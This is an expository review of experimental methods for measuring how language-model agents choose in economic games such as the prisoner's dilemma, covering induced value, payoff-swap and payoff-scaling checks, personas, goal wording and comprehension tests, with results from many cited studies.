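# Measuring how language-model agents behave strategically in games

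## What is being measured, and why payoffs are the difficulty

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, to decide what to do next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as having two parts, the model and a "harness" of ordinary code that writes the prompts, reads the answers and carries out the actions. Companies have begun to use such agents to buy things, negotiate contracts and resolve disputes, where the outcome depends on what the other side does. Researchers study how agents choose under those conditions by putting them into games, which are small situations with fixed rules. Most of the games are borrowed from experimental economics, and they let the experimenter change one thing at a time and count the choices.

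The method was developed with human subjects, who earn more money when they play well. This incentive does not carry over to a model, which only receives a sentence about points. The central difficulty of the field is determining whether that sentence affects the model's choices, and whether it would still do so if it were worded differently.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and outcomes that depend on what all of them do. A payoff is the number the experimenter assigns to an outcome for a player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives your payoff first, then the other player's.

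| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Defection is the best reply to either move here, so game theorists call it dominant. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for the other player, and if both maximize their own payoffs, they both defect and get 1 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. It is the only equilibrium in this table, although both players would prefer the 3 each they would get if they both cooperated.

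When two players play the game ten times together, each can punish defection or reward cooperation in a later round. Round ten has no later round, so defection is again the best reply there. If both players know this, nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round. Human subjects do cooperate less as the end approaches, but 10 to 20 per cent still cooperate in the final round, according to studies cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

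Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games, including this one, using a typical set-up. The prompt contains a block of rules ("Both J: 3 pts. Both F: 1 pt."), a history of earlier rounds and a question asking for this round's choice. The options are labelled with neutral letters, which the program reshuffles between trials, so that the word "cooperate" cannot influence the choice. The model replies in text, and the harness finds the letter in the reply, looks up the payoffs and adds a line to the history for the next prompt. The points reach the model only as that line of text, and nothing in the run alters the model itself. Developers do train models on numerical rewards, and an experimenter could train one on the game's points, but that would produce a new model instead of measuring the one people use.

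### From human laboratories to language models

This work began between 2022 and 2024, when researchers ran well-known human experiments on models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 class. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) ran four laboratory experiments and one field experiment, and uses the word "recapitulate" rather than "replicate" because a simulation does not directly copy the original. A review by Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, covers several more. Aher and colleagues tested models on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The models' answers followed human trends closely, but also shifted with the names and genders in the prompt. Brookins and DeBacker gave GPT-3.5 a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and asked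 it to pretend to be human. It cooperated 65.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent in a meta-analysis of human experiments. About 28 per cent of its responses contained no clear answer.

Those rates describe models several generations old, but the early studies' way of handling payment has lasted. Brookins and DeBacker promised euros in their prompt that nobody would hand over, and other studies did not mention payment. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found that, of twelve published studies, four described a hypothetical incentive in the prompt, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. They also quote a model in one of the earlier experiments that replied, correctly in the literal sense, that it could not "accept tokens as payment".

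### Induced value

Economists pay their subjects partly to control what the subjects value. An experimenter who wants to test a theory of markets needs to know what the goods are worth to the traders, and normally doesn't. Vernon Smith's solution was to have the experimenter set that value, by promising subjects a fixed sum of cash at the end for tokens that are otherwise useless. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, calls this induced value and argues that laboratory studies of "suitably motivated" people can help to build and test theories of the wider economy.

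The motivation has to meet certain conditions. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides, takes them from a second paper that Smith published in 1982. Nonsatiation means that subjects want more of the reward, whatever they already have. Saliency means that the reward depends on their actions, in a way that they know and understand; a fee for turning up does not count, since everyone gets it. Dominance means that the reward outweighs other motives, such as the effort of thinking. (It has nothing to do with dominant actions in a game.)

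Under these conditions, the experimenter can work out which action the theory predicts without knowing how much each subject values money. Let M(a) be the money that action a brings, and u(M) the value of that money to the subject. If u always rises with M, the action that maximises u(M(a)) also maximises M(a). A rich subject and a poor one should therefore both pick the action that pays more. If they don't, the theory may be wrong, the subjects may have made a mistake, or one of the conditions may have failed.

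Saliency has two parts for a language model: the model has to understand how reward depends on its actions, and reward has to actually depend on them. The experimenter can check the first by asking the model what each pair of moves would pay. The second is true only inside the text, because the model receives no actual reward. Even a model that understands the payoffs may not use them when it chooses. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) recorded the internal activations of four open-weight models over 144 two-by-two games, and found that every model's activations showed which action the payoffs favoured. With the actual size of the incentive held fixed, a stronger internal signal reliably went with more choices of the action that game theory prescribes only in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, by about five percentage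 points per standard deviation. The base version of the same model showed no such link, although the two versions made almost identical choices. The measure assumes an opponent who picks at random, and the results for one of the four models changed with that assumption, so the exact pattern may not hold up. The broader finding, that a model can have the payoff information without using it, still seems well supported.

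Nonsatiation is hard even to state for a model. For a person, it is the mild assumption that they want more money, which is a real good. A model gets no M, so u has no argument and the algebraic trick can't be applied. Experimenters can still test whether a model's choices move towards larger numbers, but they have to change the numbers to do so. Consistent choices are not enough, because a model that always split its budget equally between two accounts would pass the standard consistency test at any exchange rate between points and payoffs while ignoring the rates.

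In practice, the main problem is dominance. An economist who suspects that boredom or good manners are outweighing a small payment can raise the payment. An experimenter working with a model can change the amount in the prompt from five dollars to five thousand, but this doesn't change what the experimenter pays. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models money, in words, for correct answers on eight tasks and detected no effect on accuracy. This leaves open whether stated payoffs can influence a choice between two options, because the study concerned effort and average accuracy on half of the tasks was already at least 90 per cent without the offer.

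The competing motives, or their equivalents in a model, come from training and from the rest of the prompt. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), only the Qwen models reached the equilibrium at a substantial rate in scenarios the paper calls "tragedy-dominant". They did so only when the prompt showed the payoffs and assigned no persona (a role or character to adopt). *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents with an option to cooperate did not simply maximise their own payoff. It modelled their choices with a function that adds in the other agents' payoffs and a penalty for the distance between the players' actions.

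In a simplified version of that function, without the penalty, an agent maximizes its own payoff plus w times the other player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/4. An agent with w = 0.7 is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation is its best reply to either move. An experimenter who scores it by the printed table will record its cooperation as an error, even though it is correct by the agent's own weighting. The same choices could come from an agent with w = 0 that misread the table.

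Smith's 1982 list also includes privacy, a condition meant to address this problem. Subjects see only their own payoffs, so they have no basis for generosity or envy. A prisoner's dilemma prompt usually shows both players' payoffs, but hiding the other player's might not help much. The agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* did not know one another's payoffs, and in the model the paper fits to them, each agent estimates the other's payoffs by assuming they resemble its own.

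Induced value is disputed even for people. Gneezy (2026) objects in *Experimental methods* that participants arrive with their own motives and that researchers add a payment without thinking enough about how the two interact. The objection is stronger for models, because researchers do not pay them.

### Capability, disposition and fidelity

How much all this matters depends on what a study is meant to measure, and published work conflates three targets that are worth distinguishing.

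Strategic capability is how well an agent finds good actions for a goal it has been given. To measure it, the payoffs only need to serve as a scoring rule, with the agent taking "get as many points as you can" as its task. One way is to ask a model what it expects the opponent to do, work out the best reply to that expectation, and compare that reply with the model's actual move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4 mini in repeated games with random payoffs. Best replies to the model's stated beliefs would have earned more than its actual play in 8.5 per cent of trials when each player had two actions, and in 28.1 per cent when each had three actions. In an older example, retold by van Duijn and colleagues, two players in a coordination game want to meet but prefer different concerts. When asked, GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but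 it then did not take turns, so a questionnaire alone would have suggested a capability that was absent from its play.

Strategic disposition is how an agent tends to act when it has no goal, or only a loose one. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) computes disposition scores from play in five games. In chicken, where each player either dares or swerves and disaster follows if both dare, "risk appetite" is the fraction of rounds in which the model dares. The score is sound as a frequency and needs no assumption about what the model values. Its name is more doubtful, because a high score could equally come from a model that has worked out that its opponent keeps swerving, in which case daring is the best reply.

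Fidelity to instructions is how closely an agent's choices follow the goal a user has assigned, even when doing so loses points. Obeying the rules of the game is much easier. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test built on positions from the board game Ludo, found that DeepSeek-Chat and Claude-3.5-Haiku both kept to the rules almost perfectly but played opposite strategies. Fidelity is also easy to confuse with capability. In an early study that Lu and colleagues describe, Phelps and Russell told GPT-3.5 to be selfish and had it play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a simple programmed opponent. It cooperated modestly, but more than when they told it to be competitive. A selfish player does well to cooperate with a partner who cooperates in return, so this need not be a failure to follow the instruction.

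### Cooperation in the last round

One of Affonso's results shows how far the three readings can differ. In ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and then fell to zero.

If the game is a test of capability, with points as the goal, the Claude models made a mistake. By the table above, cooperating in the last round loses two points against a cooperator and one against a defector, and seeing this requires only noticing that no rounds remain, not a long chain of backward induction. One possible defence is that an agent that expects its counterpart to mirror its choice is in effect choosing between 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Ferraz and colleagues describe work by Meulemans and colleagues in which agents cooperate even in a final,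 one-shot dilemma when the counterpart is similar to themselves, because considering an action changes what they predict the counterpart will do. But in Affonso's data the Claude Opus models faced only scripted opponents, which follow a fixed rule, so if the models reasoned this way, they were wrong about their opponents.

If we read the result as a disposition rather than a mistake, the question is what kind of disposition it shows. Affonso suggests that these models cooperate for its own sake, citing mentions of fairness in their written reasoning, but concedes that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. The data also allow a simpler explanation, that the model copied its opponent's last move and played the final round like any other. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent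 of the time after a defection. If that habit held to the end, a final-round cooperation rate of 57 per cent is about what one would expect with six in ten opponents cooperating in round nine. Breaking down round ten by opponent would help to decide between these explanations, though the samples would be small because these models had only one trial per combination. Gemini 3 Pro clearly did play the final round differently, since over all rounds it cooperated after 77.5 per cent of its opponents' cooperative moves.

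Whether the result shows fidelity to the user depends on what the user asked for. If the instruction was to earn as many points as possible, Gemini 3 Pro followed it in round ten and the Claude models lost their user points. If it was to treat the other side fairly, the Claude models followed it and Gemini 3 Pro did not. Affonso's sample prompt includes the points but no goal, and Affonso planned versions with explicit goals but did not run them at scale. The 57 per cent and the zero are therefore evidence about disposition. They are evidence of skill or obedience only if we assume that the models took the points as their goal.

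## Setting payoffs and checking that they guide choices

Experimenters can't pay a model, but they choose how its prompt describes the stakes, and they have five main options. This choice largely determines whether a study measures capability, disposition or fidelity.

| What the prompt adds | Example | Target it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a table, with no goal | "Both pick A: 3 points each" | Disposition |
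| Hypothetical money | "Each point is worth $0.50" | Disposition, in comparison with paid human subjects |
| An explicit goal | "Earn as many points as you can" | Capability |
| A persona with priorities | "You run a factory and care most about profit" | Fidelity, or the simulation of a kind of person |
| A principal to represent | "You act for a tenant who can pay at most $1,500 a month" | Fidelity in delegated work |

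If a prompt offers an agent points but gives it no goal, the experimenter can't count equilibrium play as the right answer. Using hypothetical money as the payoff lets the instructions match those that human subjects read. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) adapted their instructions from an experiment with 112 people and told GPT-4o that each point was worth $0.50.

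An explicit goal needs careful wording. "Earn as many points as you can" and "earn more than your opponent" can favour different choices. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, steady mutual cooperation earns many points but leaves the players tied. The goal can also contradict the payoff table. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used existing prompts that describe the outcomes as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese versions ask the player to maximise a reward, so a model that followed them literally would seek the largest penalty.

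A persona gives the model priorities but usually no way to weigh them against each other, so the model has to decide, for example, how much profit would justify a scandal. Personas that consist of a single adjective are worse. In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) told Claude 3 Opus that it was one of six kinds of assistant and found that "witty" produced more game-theoretically rational play than "rational" did.

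When an agent plays on behalf of a client (its principal), the payoffs belong to the client. An agent that compromises to be nice is giving away its client's money, so generosity counts against it in a way that it would not if the points were its own. The prompt therefore has to describe what the client wants and what the client would not want done on their behalf.

### Swapping the payoffs

Whichever option the experimenter picks, the study needs an incentive check, a test of whether choices change with the stated payoffs as they should. In the first half of the check, the experimenter keeps the wording fixed, changes the payoffs so that a different action becomes the best reply, and sees whether the agent switches to it.

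*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) contains a convenient set of payoffs for this. It uses the same prompt format for four games and changes only the numbers. A is the cooperative action in each game. The table gives your own points.

| Game | Other picks A: you pick A / B | Other picks B: you pick A / B | Best reply to A | Best reply to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | B | B |
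| Snowdrift | 3 / 5 | 1 / 0 | B | A |
| Stag hunt | 5 / 3 | 0 / 1 | A | B |
| Harmony | 5 / 1 | 3 / 0 | A | A |

The four games cover every possible pattern of best replies, which gives the experimenter eight questions of the form "the other player picks A; what do you pick?" An agent gets four of the eight right if it always picks A, always picks B, copies the other player, or does the opposite of the other player. Only an agent that uses the payoffs can reliably do better than half. A usable summary is how often the agent picks A when A is best minus how often it picks A when B is best, which is 1 if it always follows the payoffs and 0 if it uses a rule that ignores them.

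Announcing the other player's move makes the model a second mover, and second movers may want to reward or punish. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the moves simultaneous and using only the prisoner's dilemma and harmony, where one action is best whatever the other player does. In snowdrift and stag hunt, the best simultaneous choice depends on what the model expects the other player to do, so a "wrong" answer could just reflect an unusual expectation.

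*Cheap Talk* always labels the cooperative option A and the other B, and always lists A first. It acknowledges that it did not rerun its main experiment with the labels and order swapped. A model that tends to pick the first option would look cooperative in every game. On the eight questions, this bias could not produce a false pass, but it could make a model fail when it would otherwise pass, so the labels and their order should rotate as the payoffs change.

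GPT-4o did badly on a similar test. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues gave it a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying, with six sets of payoffs and 50 sessions. In the original experiment, human first movers cooperated 18 per cent of the time with the payoffs least favourable to cooperation and 43 per cent with the most favourable. GPT-4o cooperated 94 to 100 per cent of the time, whatever the payoffs.

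A first mover who expects cooperation in return may do well by cooperating, so a high cooperation rate does not by itself show that a model ignores the payoffs. The published averages allow a sharper test, which compares GPT-4o's first moves with the moves its own stated expectations favour. In one payoff set, a player receives 90 for defecting against a cooperator, 45 for mutual cooperation, 15 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating against a defector. On average, GPT-4o expected a 63 per cent chance of cooperation if it cooperated and 32 per cent if it defected. Cooperating is then worth 0.63 × 45 + 0.37 × 10, or about 32 points, and defecting is worth 0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 15, or 39. The same calculation favours defection in three of the six payoff sets (two of them narrowly) and cooperation in the other three. GPT-4o cooperated almost as often in the first group (95 per cent of sessions)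 as in the second (99 per cent).

It did respond to payoffs in the ultimatum game, where it accepted nearly every unequal offer until its share fell to 15 points against the proposer's 85. It then accepted only 54 per cent of the time, although refusing left it with 10 points. The smaller share therefore made it more likely to choose the action that gave it fewer points.

The same paper ran two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which almost never cooperated, and describes them as sensitive to incentives. The dilemma results don't establish that. Both models expected little cooperation from the other player whatever they did, so defection was their best move under all six payoff sets, and a model that always defects would have produced the same data. Better evidence is that both accepted every ultimatum offer, including the one of 15 points, which rules out a simple habit of picking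 the unfriendly action. A game like harmony, where cooperation is the selfish choice, would have settled whether they respond to incentives or always defect. GPT-4o also had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room to reason, whereas o3-mini and o4-mini reason before they answer, and this difference might matter.

### Multiplying the payoffs

The second half of the check changes the payoffs in a way that should not affect choices, usually by multiplying them all by the same positive number. If the payoffs are an agent's utilities, the agent ranks uncertain prospects by their average payoff. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes every average ten times as large, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding the same constant to every payoff also leaves it unchanged. In general, u′ = ku + c represents the same preferences as u whenever k is positive, so best replies and equilibria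 stay the same. Han and colleagues point out that the predicted effect of such a change is exactly zero, which is rare in work on prompts.

The scaling test's prediction assumes that the printed payoffs are everything the agent cares about and that the agent doesn't react to the form of the numbers. Neither assumption is safe, and an agent that attends to payoffs could still fail the test for several legitimate reasons.

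The payoffs may be money, in which case their scale can affect choices. Suppose you think the other player in the stag hunt above is equally likely to pick either action. A gives you 5 or nothing, for an average of 2.5, and B gives you 3 or 1, for an average of 2. In dollars you might choose A. In millions of dollars most people would take B, because the first million matters much more to them than the fifth. This is rational, since utility need not rise in proportion to money. Han and colleagues cite evidence that human cooperation also responds to the stakes, though the effects are usually modest. The difference between money and utility can't explain such an effect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant at any scale.

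Choice may also be noisy, so that an agent picks the better of two actions more often than the worse one, but not always. Under logit choice, it picks the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in payoff and β is the precision, a measure of how reliably the agent notices differences. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points in the standard dilemma, so an agent with β = 0.5 defects 73 per cent of the time. With the same β and the same preference for more points, it would defect practically always if the payoffs were multiplied by ten, and 52 per cent of the time if they were divided by ten.

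The third possibility is a motive that doesn't scale with the payoffs. If a model puts a fixed value of 5 points on being agreeable, the 2 points it gains from defecting at the original scale won't outweigh that value, but the 20 points it gains at ten times the scale will. Multiplying the payoffs then works much as raising pay does in a human laboratory, and the scale at which behaviour flips gives a rough estimate of the competing motive's strength. Han and colleagues note that the story in the prompt and the persona in their own design do not scale with the payoffs.

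Noise and fixed motives both predict a shift towards the better-paying action as the payoffs rise. A shift in the other direction, or a zigzag, fits neither and suggests that the model is reacting to the digits as text. A study should therefore test several scales, not just two. Han and colleagues used ten in a repeated dilemma, and models often moved in opposite directions. Their experiment followed an earlier scaled version of the game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025).

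An experimenter can also keep the payoff table fixed and change how much money each point is worth. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues raised the value of GPT-4o's points from $0.50 to $50 and then to $5,000. First movers in the dilemma cooperated 97, 95 and 95 per cent of the time. Rates in individual cells changed more, but in no consistent direction; acceptance of the 15-point ultimatum offer, for example, went from 54 to 76 to 64 per cent. The paper reasonably presents this as a robustness check, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o responds to payoffs and ignores only their units, because an agent that ignores payoffs altogether would also be unaffected by a ten-thousandfold change in them. The check is therefore informative only for a model that has already passed the swap.

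The same caution applies to models whose choices hardly vary. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models, and all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the plain one-shot dilemma. Scaling the payoffs can't show anything about those eight models in that game, because their choices barely vary to begin with. The main experiment did produce variation, by telling each model, as a percentage, how similar its decision-making was to the other player's. Six of the nine went from full defection at 0 per cent to full cooperation at 100 per cent.

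That switch is a good place to run both halves of the check, as the paper's model of behaviour shows. Suppose both players cooperate, and if you switch to defecting, the other player does too with probability b. With the standard payoffs, staying gives you 3. Switching gives you 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4b on average, so cooperation holds once b reaches 1/2. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves that threshold at 1/2, while raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 lowers it to 1/4. The first change should therefore leave the switching point alone, and the second should move it in a known direction. Kundu and colleagues also varied the payoffs, and report that choices adapted quite predictably and in line with their model. They took only ten samples per decision, so they could have missed small departures from its predictions, and a language model like GPT-5.4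 mini, which defected at every level of similarity, has no switching point to test. This is still the most encouraging result of this kind for recent language models.

### Preserving the equilibrium is not enough

Scaling payoffs changes the numbers without changing the game's solution. In 2024, Hua and colleagues tested a broader class of changes, allowing any that kept the same Nash equilibria, on the view that a rational agent should then choose as before. They ran Claude 3 Opus ten times on each version of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defected much more often with the classic payoffs than with either altered version, and choices in the stag hunt also shifted. Hua and colleagues concluded that the model was either inconsistent or swayed by irrational factors.

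Claude 3 Opus may have been following the payoffs in the altered tables while giving a little weight to its counterpart's payoff. In one version of the dilemma, a player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, −300 for cooperating against a defector and −299 for mutual defection. This is the standard 3, 5, 0, 1 game with 300 points taken away from a player whenever the other one defects. A purely selfish agent has the same incentive to defect as before, since defecting still gains it 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. But defecting now lowers the other player's payoff by about 300 points. Suppose an agent adds w times the other player's payoff to its own. In the standard game, w must be above 2/3 for it to cooperate with a cooperator, while in the altered game a w of 1/100 is enough.

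The stag hunt has a different problem because it has two equilibria, so the right choice depends on what you expect the other player to do. With the payoffs in the table of four games, hunting the stag (action A) is better if you think the other player will join in with a probability above 1/3. In one of the altered versions, the hunt pays 300 if both join and nothing if you go alone, while staying out pays 1 for certain. Hunting is then better at any probability above 1/300. The equilibria are the same, but a sensible agent that puts the probability between 1/300 and 1/3 would switch from staying out to hunting.

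A payoff change that shouldn't affect choices has to preserve the payoff differences between a player's actions, not just the equilibria. One way to do this is to add a constant to the tested player's payoffs in every outcome where the other player makes a particular move, and to leave the other player's payoffs alone. Whether the tested player gets the bonus depends only on the other player's move, so the bonus can't favour either action. It makes no difference to a selfish agent, a noisy logit agent or one that gives weight to the other's payoff, though an agent that dislikes unequal outcomes could still respond. In that respect it is a better null test than scaling, which can change a noisy agent's choices. Nobody in the work covered here seems to have run this test on its own.

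### Personas against visible payoffs

Unlike the checks so far, which change the payoffs, *When Identity Overrides Incentives* keeps them fixed and varies whether the agents see them and whether the agents have a persona. Each game has four players, an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, who each choose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. In 41 scenarios, the coordinated green outcome is an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium is a tragedy of the commons, where players damage a shared resource by each doing what is best for themselves. Four open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each played all four roles in four conditions, with or without personas and with payoffs visible or hidden. Each model played each scenario five times per condition, which makes 60 runs per model and condition in the tragedy scenarios.

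In those scenarios, play never or almost never reached the equilibrium, except in one condition. With the payoffs visible and no persona, Qwen-7B reached it in 65 per cent of runs and Qwen-32B in 90 per cent, while Llama and Mistral never did. These success rates are the figures to cite. The paper also gives the tragedy's share of all the equilibria that each Qwen model reached in that condition, 39.6 per cent for the 7B model and 88.6 per cent for the 32B, but these shares are hard to reconcile with the success rates. Calculated from the run counts, they would be nearer 27 and 61 per cent, unless many of the equilibria were of neither named kind.

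Results from the green scenarios count against the idea that personas suppress payoff-following in Qwen and that removing them restores it. An agent that follows payoffs should reach the equilibrium in both kinds of scenario. With no persona and the payoffs visible, Qwen-32B reached it in 90 per cent of runs in the tragedy scenarios but only 16.6 per cent in the green ones, compared with 96.1 per cent in the green ones when it had no persona and could not see the payoffs. A run counts only if all four players choose correctly, so the low figure overstates how often each player erred (if the four were equally reliable and independent, about 64 per cent of individual choices were right). Even so, Qwen-32B seems to have leaned towards the hard-nosed option once its persona was removed, rather than maximising its payoff, which the tragedy scenarios alone would not have shown.

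The zeros need similarly careful interpretation. With personas, models still chose green actions in only 20 to 59 per cent of cases in the tragedy scenarios, so many individual choices did follow the payoffs. A single role that always refused, such as an activist who always campaigned, would keep the joint rate at zero. The visible payoffs were also given as a table of 16 outcomes with four numbers each, which is a lot for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters to use correctly, so models that failed to follow the payoffs may not have understood them.

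The two conditions also differ in more than the persona. Agents with a persona got a description of their interests. Agents without one got a prompt that called them players in a strategic game and told them to choose "based on the payoff information provided". According to an appendix, the instructions also asked them to identify a Nash equilibrium when payoffs were visible. So the experiment can't separate the effect of removing the persona from the effect of telling agents to follow the payoffs. A cleaner version would add a condition with neither the persona nor that instruction, and one with both. All four models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are probably a poor guide to current systems, but the design is worth repeating on them.

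### Orders and obedience

That confound leads to a general objection. If the prompt orders a model to maximise its points and the model does so, the experimenter learns that it obeys, but not what it wants or how it would act without the order. The objection is right about disposition, so it is a mistake to report maximising play under orders as evidence that a model is selfish.

The usual reply is that delegated agents always act under instructions. A test of how well a purchasing agent will serve a buyer should therefore include the buyer's instruction in the prompt, because leaving it out would make the test less realistic. I think this reply holds for tests of capability and fidelity, with two reservations.

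A model may not pursue the goal its prompt gives it, so experiments should measure whether it does rather than assume it. When Lu, Dhanda and colleagues described GPT-4o in its prompt as purely self-interested, it cooperated less often as a first mover, 66 per cent of the time instead of 97. But as a second mover facing a cooperator, it still cooperated at least 98 per cent of the time under every set of payoffs, including one where defecting would have doubled its points from 45 to 90. When a model has been told what goal to pursue, a low score can therefore mean that it didn't understand the game, didn't follow the instruction or couldn't find the best move.

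Unusual instructions are more informative than usual ones, because a model can't follow them correctly just out of habit. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the dictator game, in which one player picks between two divisions of money and the other has no say. They assigned models one of four preferences: equality, self-interest, the largest joint income, or the largest income for the other player. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all followed the first two without error. GPT-3 was right 30 to 50 per cent of the time for joint income, and once in thirty tries for altruism. GPT-3.5 was right 60 to 100 per cent of the time for altruism, and in one example it confused the other player's income with the total. GPT-4 made one mistake across all four preferences. Models had therefore mostly overcome the difficulty by 2023 for a choice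 this simple, but the same method would still be useful in harder games. The most extreme version is to tell a model to earn as few points as possible. If its choices reverse when "most" becomes "fewest", it must be using both the payoff table and the instruction.

The other reservation is that users often give loose instructions. A user writes "get me a good price" rather than specifying a function to maximise, so the model has to decide how hard to push, whether to bluff and what the other side deserves. Those decisions again reflect its disposition. An experimenter can measure how much the wording matters by running the same game with no goal, a loose goal and an exact one. The exact goal is harmless if the choices agree, but if they differ, results obtained with it are a poor guide to how the agent will behave in actual use.

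### When the check fails

A failed check limits what an author can claim from the data. If choices don't follow the payoffs when they are swapped, the author should first report whether the model could state the payoffs correctly. If it couldn't, the study has found a failure of comprehension. If it could, the choice frequencies still describe how the model behaves under that prompt. It may be useful to know, for example, that an agent cooperates about 95 per cent of the time whatever the payoffs before letting it negotiate. But the data can't support claims that assume the model was pursuing the payoffs. Distance from equilibrium no longer measures irrationality, and preference weights estimated from the choices misdescribe a fixed habit as a preference.

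If choices follow the payoff swap but change with payoff scale, the author should report choice rates at every scale tested, state the scale behind each headline number, and avoid comparing rates with a study that used different payoffs. Results should be reported for each model, including those that fail the checks, because dropping them would leave only models that follow payoffs and make models in general look more strategic than they are. The author should also quote the exact sentence that gave the model its goal, or note that there was none.

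Showing that a change made no difference takes more data than most of these studies collected. If a model defects in ten trials out of ten, its true rate of cooperation could still be as high as about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating the difference between two conditions to within ten percentage points takes about 190 trials in each when the rates are near one half. Ten trials per cell are enough to detect a model that switches from one action to the other, which is all the swap requires, but they are too few to establish that multiplying the payoffs had no effect.

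## Running the game and recording the choice

Once the payoffs pass these checks, an experimenter can run the game. The result can depend on seemingly minor decisions about how to word the rules, what history to show the agent and how the program reads its answer.

### From the rules to a recorded choice

The rules should cover what each player can do, the payoffs for every outcome, and how many rounds there are or how likely the game is to continue, without recommending a move. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that calls defection "a great strategy", which would bias the data heavily. The name of a famous game can also act as a hint. When Sreedhar and Chilton (2025), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play the ultimatum game without explaining it, neither model needed the explanation, and both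 had presumably also learned a good deal about how people play. Leaving out the name doesn't always prevent recognition. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, described a game from a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt in neutral terms, and in one version 42 per cent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies still named one of the two economists. Newly generated games guard against this.

The next step is a comprehension test made up of questions with known answers. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) asked about the rules (the lowest payoff a player can get in a round), the sequence of moves (what a player did in round 5) and the running totals. It repeated the questions in every round of three 100-round games, because a model that understands the rules at the start may still lose track later. The experimenter should ask the questions in a copy of the conversation, so that the playing agent never sees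 them, and should set the pass mark before looking at any choices.

A model can pass such a test and still fail to find the best move. *PyGAAMAS*, a project that compares models such as GPT-4.5 and Llama 3 on simple games, separates the two problems by varying how much help the prompt gives. In a game with one dominant action, Llama 3 chose it 17 per cent of the time when the prompt gave only the payoffs, 90 per cent when the prompt added that the other action was worse in every case, and always when the prompt named the best action. The low rate looks like a failure to work out the best action, not a preference against it.

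The names and order of the options should vary here, as in the incentive check. Affonso drew them at random. Foster ran 12 versions of each prompt equally often, combining three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning each pair to the options, and both orders. Exact balance is safer with few trials because random draws can be uneven. Either way, the log should record which version produced each answer.

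The history that the agent sees is part of the game. Affonso's agents saw every earlier round, whereas Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, showed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model only the last ten rounds of a thirty-round prisoner's dilemma. If the model's opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move, and both have defected for ten rounds, the visible history is identical to one against an opponent that always defects. A model that expects more defection hasn't misread that history, and a fair score has to allow for this.

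The program also has to find the choice in the reply, so the prompt should specify a fixed form for it. Foster asked models to reason and then end with the sentence "Therefore, I choose X". A prompt that allows only a single letter makes replies easier to process but may not measure the same behaviour. In one condition, Gemma 4 always picked the first action listed when it answered immediately, but picked the action with the larger prize 99.8 per cent of the time when it reasoned first.

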